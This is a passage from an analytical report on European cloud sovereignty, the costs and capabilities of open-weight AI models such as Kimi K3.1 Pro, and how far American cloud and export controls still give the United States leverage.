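### Whether customers have moved

Public bodies have made the clearest moves so far, as Clayton and colleagues' model would predict. Finland's justice ministry postponed plans to put its election system on Amazon's cloud. The French government is replacing American video-conferencing tools with an open-source one. The Dutch parliament has asked its government to rely less on American clouds.

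Surveys and forecasts suggest much wider interest. In one survey cited by the Commission, 84% of European cloud users were using or planning to use sovereign services. Broadcom, which sells software for private clouds, published the survey. The research company Gartner expects spending on sovereign cloud infrastructure to grow by 38% a year for five years, a fivefold increase. Some of that money may go to the hyperscalers' own sovereign services, so the growth would not necessarily mean that customers are leaving them.

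Market shares show no general move away from American providers. European providers have held about 15% of the European market since 2022, and the three hyperscalers' worldwide share has barely changed. However, the Commission's detailed comparison of companies dates from 2024, so it would miss most of the reaction to President Trump's second term. *Can Europe's tech firms really replace Amazon, Google and Microsoft?* (Euronews, 2026) reports that European alternatives are growing but remain much smaller than the American companies.

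Price does not seem to be the main obstacle to switching to European cloud providers. According to a report by the consultancy Leitmotiv, cited by the European Commission, they charge a fifth to a tenth as much as Amazon for some computing resources. If customers stay with Amazon despite this difference, they must value its wider range of services or find it expensive to move. The comparison may leave out the work of combining several European services to replace one American package.

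Another widely quoted figure, €264 billion a year, overstates what European clouds could win. The EU's open-source strategy describes it as spending on American proprietary IT products and services, while the impact assessment describes it as the amount that purchases of cloud software add to the American economy. It is larger than the forecast for the whole European cloud market in 2028, so it must cover more than rented computing.

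### What caused the programme

American cloud and AI controls did not start Europe's programme. Gaia-X dates from 2019, and in 2022 France added protection against foreign law to SecNumCloud. Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, recommended a cloud and AI law in his 2024 report on European competitiveness. The Commission began consulting that October, before the Diffusion Rule and the sanctions on the International Criminal Court. The suspension of Anthropic's models came too late to shape the bill, though Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans* argues that the suspension drew far more attention to the subject than the Commission could have.

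Different parts of the bill respond to different worries:

- The data centre zones and the credit for European technology are mainly industrial policy. Europe would want more computing capacity even if it trusted the United States completely.
- The rules on where data is stored and who can read it respond largely to surveillance law.
- The rules against foreign disruption and sanctions respond to the possibility of a cut-off, which the court's experience made easier to imagine.

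Only the last group follows closely from the American use of power over cloud companies, and other disputes matter there too. Trump imposed tariffs on European goods in 2025, and in January 2026 he threatened more against countries that opposed an American takeover of Greenland. Neither dispute was about computing, but European officials now have more reason to take seriously the possibility that a government willing to threaten allies over territory might also threaten their cloud services. The United States has also pressed the EU to weaken its rules for technology companies.

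The limits on foreign ownership at levels 3 and 4 are the best evidence that fear of coercion shaped the bill, because industrial policy alone could have relied on subsidies. These limits do not show which American actions caused the fear. Europe would probably have proposed most of this bill even if the United States had never restricted chips or models. Without the sanctions on the court, however, the rules on disruption might have been weaker or harder to justify.

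### What Europe can replace and what the United States would lose

European clouds are good enough for much ordinary work. The Commission finds that their basic services, such as storage and virtual machines, are as good as the hyperscalers'. They are weaker in tools for building AI and in services that combine data analysis with other functions.

European providers also could not take over quickly. If the three hyperscalers stopped serving Europe, European providers would have to take on another 70% of the market, almost five times the 15% they serve now, and there is little spare data centre space. They could protect a few essential services, but most customers would have no replacement. Their 15% share therefore protects Europe less than Clayton and colleagues' formula implies.

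American control over European computing has held so far, since most customers remain on American clouds and the others still need American chips. If the bill succeeds, defence ministries, courts and hospitals will be the first to leave. Few of them are customers that American AI controls are meant to stop. Their departure would somewhat reduce American influence over allied governments but would not help a Chinese laboratory train a model.

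The United States would also find it harder to track dangerous customers who moved to a European provider such as OVHcloud, because an American identity rule would not apply there. The EU could impose its own identity rule. It already has its own sanctions and has worked with the United States to cut off Russian banks and companies. Similar cooperation on AI would depend on relations between the two, and threats that push European ministries off American clouds also make that cooperation harder.

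## Open-weight models run on users' own hardware

A hospital that leaves Microsoft for a European cloud still needs an AI model to run there, and it can download a good one without anyone's permission. The strongest downloadable models come from China. Critics of cloud controls fear that refusing people access to American AI pushes them towards these models, which no one, including the United States, can take back.

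### What a download changes

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 within hours in June 2026 because users only received answers from a server. The Chinese developer Moonshot gave up that power over Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, when it published the weights on the model-sharing site Hugging Face for what TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) calls "independent deployment".

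Moonshot keeps some legal control through licensing. The license of its previous model, Kimi K3, has a clause for companies that sell access to the model as a service, according to the American cloud company Lambda. Such a clause matters to a hosting company that Moonshot could sue, but not to a military laboratory.

Downloading a model also doesn't give users the means to make the next one. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the usual definition of open source requires.

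Running a model takes far less computing than training it. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026. A model needs roughly two operations per active parameter to process one token, which is a word or part of a word. Kimi K2.5 has about 32 billion active parameters, so a 1,000-token reply takes about 6.4 × 10¹³ operations. Training the model therefore took as much computing as about 90 billion such replies.

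### The hardware for one copy of Kimi K3

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would fill 1.4 terabytes at four bits each. The actual files take up 1.56 terabytes, according to Hyperstack's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026). The model uses only 104 billion parameters for any one token, but it may need any of the others for the next, so the chips' memory has to hold the whole model, plus the text it is processing. vLLM's *Kimi-K3* (2026), a guide from the makers of a popular program for running models, puts the minimum memory at about 1.68 terabytes.

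| Nvidia chip | Memory per chip | Chips for one copy |
|---|---:|---:|
| H100 | 80 GB | 32 |
| H200 | 141 GB | 16 |
| B300 | 288 GB | 8 |

In theory, 21 H100s have enough memory for Kimi K3, but the model divides evenly only across certain numbers of chips. Sixteen are too few, and the next workable number is 32. Hyperstack, a cloud company, ran Kimi K3 on 32 of its own H100s at $64 an hour, or about $47,000 a month. This was its rate for spare capacity, which it can reclaim when other customers need it.

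Paying for access is usually cheaper than renting chips. Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is the same size as Kimi K3 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). A company that sends three tokens for every one it receives pays an average of $4 per million, so $47,000 a month would cover almost 12 billion tokens. To match that price, the rented chips would have to process about 4,400 tokens per second around the clock.

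Eight B300s at about $40,000 each would cost $320,000, not counting the server, electricity and staff. The same money would buy 80 billion tokens from Moonshot. A company that used ten billion tokens a month would spend that much in eight months, but one that used a billion a month would take nearly seven years, by which time the chips would be badly out of date.

Most small organisations therefore have no financial reason to run a model this large themselves, though a hospital with confidential records might still think the extra cost worthwhile. Many jobs need only a small model. Mozilla, for example, describes farmers in East Africa who diagnose cassava disease with a model that runs offline on a phone.

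Rules based on compute thresholds would miss almost all of these users. Thirty-two H100s provide about 4% of the capacity at which the November 2026 rule on data centres serving Chinese companies begins to apply.

### How far open models trail closed ones

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days open models lag behind closed ones. Raschka takes an open model's score on the Progress Index, a scale from the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026), and finds the first date on which a publicly available closed model scored as high. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open models with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368 points.

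The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, which put it 177 days behind. China's lead over the United States in open models was therefore about three months. Amazon is one of the three companies central to the cloud chokepoint, but it published Ergo's weights on 1 December, so users can now bypass that chokepoint by running the model on their own hardware.

Epoch AI uses a different set of tests and finds that open models have trailed by an average of four months since January 2026. Both estimates count only models that the public can use, and American developers may reach the same scores earlier in private.

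Kimi K3.1 Pro trails Claude Opus 5.5 by more on harder tests. When it appeared in October, it scored 55 on the Intelligence Index, another scale from Artificial Analysis, three points behind Claude Opus 5.5. Four days later the company introduced a new version of the index, with harder tests and 60% of the score based on questions or answers that developers cannot see. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 on the new version and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58.

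*How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found a similar pattern across 17 tests. It puts the lag at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can prepare for public tests, deliberately or by accident, so open models are probably further behind than their public scores suggest.

The gap also depends on the task. *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), a Korean summary of Moonshot's results, reports that the model scored 65.7% on command-line programming tasks, almost level with Claude Opus 5.5's 66.4%, but only 31.5% on a test of rebuilding whole programs, where a closed model scored 65.0%. 问舟's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (2026) reports that it came first among open models but 13th overall in a ranking based on more than 17,500 sessions with real users.

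A gap of several months would matter a great deal to a bank defending itself against the newest hacking tools, but much less to an insurer sorting claims, because a model that sorts claims well in September can still do so in December. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), from the newsletter Interconnects, predicts that open models will gain most in repetitive work of this kind.

### Who uses Chinese models outside China

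Chinese open models overtook American ones in downloads during 2025. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a study by researchers at MIT, Hugging Face and elsewhere, found that Chinese models made up about 17% of downloads from Hugging Face over a year, compared with about 16% for American models. Downloads are a rough measure of use, because one engineer may download the same model many times and never use it.

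Usage data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, show a similar rise. OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz reported that Chinese open models grew from about 1% of the service's traffic in late 2024 to an average of 13% over the following year. OpenRouter attracts developers who like to compare models, so the share among ordinary companies is probably lower. Interconnects points out that many people still pay for the best closed models, and that use of open models is concentrated in a few.

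Some national projects build on Chinese open-weight models. AI Singapore, a government-funded programme, used American models for earlier versions of Sea-Lion, its family of models for Southeast Asian languages, but built a 2025 version on Alibaba's Qwen. In the Emirates, a state university and G42 built the reasoning model K2 Think on Qwen the same year, although G42 had earlier moved away from Chinese hardware.

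It can be hard to say what counts as dependence, as in South Korea. The government pays several companies to develop "sovereign" models, and in January 2026 it dropped the internet company Naver, whose entry used a component of Qwen. SK Telecom's entry has 688 billion parameters, and its designers chose the number of attention heads, the parts of the model that relate words to one another, partly on the basis of Moonshot's published findings, according to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). SK Telecom would lose little if Moonshot stopped publishing, because it has already learned what it needed.

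Large European companies often use models from several countries. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* reports that Siemens uses the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen alongside American and European ones. Renault has worked with models from Google, Microsoft, Mistral and DeepSeek, among others. The telecoms company Orange and the software company ChapsVision also combine models from all three regions. If one supplier disappears, these companies can move at least some of their work to another.

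The researchers Raconteur interviewed nevertheless thought most European companies put performance and price ahead of sovereignty. Zach Meyers of the Centre on Regulation in Europe thought companies with valuable trade secrets were more concerned about sovereignty, and suggested that this concern had influenced the Dutch chip-machine maker ASML's decision to buy a stake in Mistral.

### Whether refusals caused the shift

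American developers have twice drawn wide attention by refusing Chinese customers. In June 2024 OpenAI, which had never officially offered its service in China, warned developers there that it would start blocking their access on 9 July. In September 2025 Anthropic barred any company, wherever it operates, that is more than half owned by companies from China or other unsupported countries.

Within days of OpenAI's warning, the Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and Zhipu offered affected customers free use or help with switching. Zhipu made a similar offer to users of Anthropic's models in 2025. The refusals therefore gave Chinese developers some business they might not otherwise have had.

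But these restrictions did not start the open releases. *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard (Lambert, 2026), begins its timeline with Meta's LLaMA in February 2023, when no one had restricted Meta's access. DeepSeek published its V2 model in May 2024, before OpenAI's warning. Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Zhipu's GLM-4.5 appeared in July 2025, before Anthropic's ban.

Chinese developers had other reasons to publish their models. Publishing lets a little-known company get programmers around the world to try its work, and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that openness helped it attract talent. Competition then pushed other companies to publish too. DeepSeek V2 was so cheap that it set off a price war in China, and companies struggle to charge much for a closed model when a rival gives away one that is nearly as good. Baidu's chief executive had argued for keeping models closed,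 but the company published the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025, after DeepSeek's success. The Chinese government also encourages open-source AI, including in its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025.

Scarce computing power probably also encouraged open releases, and American chip controls contributed to that scarcity. In February 2025 DeepSeek stopped customers from adding credit to their accounts because its servers could not keep up with demand. A developer with too few chips to serve its users can publish the weights and let other companies run the model on theirs. The chip controls may therefore have encouraged open releases more than OpenAI's and Anthropic's refusals did, though a company short of chips could have raised its prices instead.

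American companies have much less reason than European ones to fear an American cut-off, but Airbnb also uses a Chinese model. Its chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that its customer service system relied heavily on Qwen, which he called good, fast and cheap. European companies may choose Chinese models for the same reasons, so their choice is weak evidence that they fear a cut-off. Siemens and Renault also described their mix of suppliers within weeks of the Fable 5 suspension, too soon for them to have built all of it in response.

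The savings can be smaller than the price per token suggests. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs half as much per token as Claude Opus 5.5, according to Willison, but it uses a lot of tokens. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Artificial Analysis reports that the model used 150 million output tokens on the older version of its index, compared with a median of 87 million for similar models.

Companies may stop releasing model weights if doing so no longer helps their business. Bloomberg reported in November 2026 that Alibaba had launched its new flagship, Qwen4-Max, without releasing the weights. Alibaba has published many smaller Qwen models, but it also offered Qwen3-Max only through its own servers in 2025, according to Epoch AI data. A country that relies on Chinese open models could find that its supplier publishes only its weaker models.

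### What governments can still control

The United States cannot recall Kimi K3.1 Pro, but it can make the next Kimi model harder to train by limiting Moonshot's access to computing. Moonshot has rented most of its Nvidia chips abroad, and the November 2026 rule is meant to restrict such rentals. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* explains that the company made K3.1 Pro by training Kimi K3 further, with much more computing than it had previously used at that stage.

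Limits on compute would have to be tight, however, because a developer that follows others can often get similar results with less computing. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch AI's index, and OpenAI's GPT-5, released about six months earlier, scored 150. Epoch AI's estimates imply that Kimi K2.5 took less than a tenth as much computing to train, though it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative.

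American companies can also make distillation harder. DoNews' *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, a Chinese opinion column, describes how Chinese developers had two quiet months after American ones strengthened their defences in 2026, and how critics took this as proof that the Chinese developers had depended on copying. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro ended the quiet period, which makes it less likely that distillation was the main source of China's progress. However, Moonshot could have collected useful answers from American models before the defences improved.

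Organisations that use open models on a large scale can also rent the machines, including from American cloud companies. CoreWeave offers Kimi K3 on groups of at least eight chips, and Lambda runs it on 16. The US government could order both companies to refuse a customer.

Most spending on AI hardware still goes to shared data centres. The research company IDC estimated that cloud and other shared data centres received about 84% of the $82 billion that organisations spent on AI hardware in the second quarter of 2025, leaving roughly $13 billion for on-premises machines. The estimate is more than a year old, and it does not show how many on-premises buyers wanted to avoid American control rather than save money or protect their data.

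Open weights still weaken an American cloud company's control over its customers, because the same files run on anybody's hardware. If CoreWeave closed a Varnian bank's account, the bank would need eight suitable chips from another provider, but it would not have to find and test a new model. That is much easier than replacing all of Amazon's services, though the bank would still depend on Nvidia.

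### Bargaining power and dangerous abilities

Open models have reduced American leverage over companies that do ordinary work. Suppose a Varnian insurer earns 100 a year with the best American model and would earn 95 with Kimi K3.1 Pro. In Clayton and colleagues' model, the United States could demand concessions worth at most 5 by threatening to withdraw the American model, even if the insurer never switches. American refusals explain only a small part of this loss of leverage, since Chinese developers would probably have published their models anyway.

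The United States has more leverage when closed models are further ahead of open ones. If the same insurer's security team would earn the company 40 more with a model like Mythos 5, the United States could ask for much more in return. But open models keep catching up with earlier closed ones, so this leverage lasts only as long as American developers stay ahead.

Control over dangerous abilities has suffered more, because it fails if even one hostile user has the ability. Some open models can already help with serious attacks. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. The provider of a closed model can close the account of a user who asks for such help, which is impossible when the user runs GLM-5.3 on their own machines.

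The developer can remove some abilities before publishing a model. *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* reports that Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, and the model's score on the company's own test of exploiting software flaws fell from 90.5% to 81.0%. That reduction is modest, and a skilled user could reverse it with further training. Governments have few means of requiring more. Mozilla writes that the US government debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A ban would have had little effect on hackers abroad, who could keep the copies they already had.

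For abilities like these, controlling access to the best closed model mainly delays when people can get them from open models, perhaps by three months on the estimate most generous to open models and eight to ten on the least generous. In June 2026 there may have been no delay, since Kimi K2.7 could already find the flaws that led the government to restrict Fable 5. The value of any delay depends on how defenders use it. Banks and hospitals can use a stronger model to find and repair their own weaknesses before anyone can find them with an open model. Firefox's developers could also shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it, which would help against attacks that use GLM-5.3, regardless of who controls the cloud.
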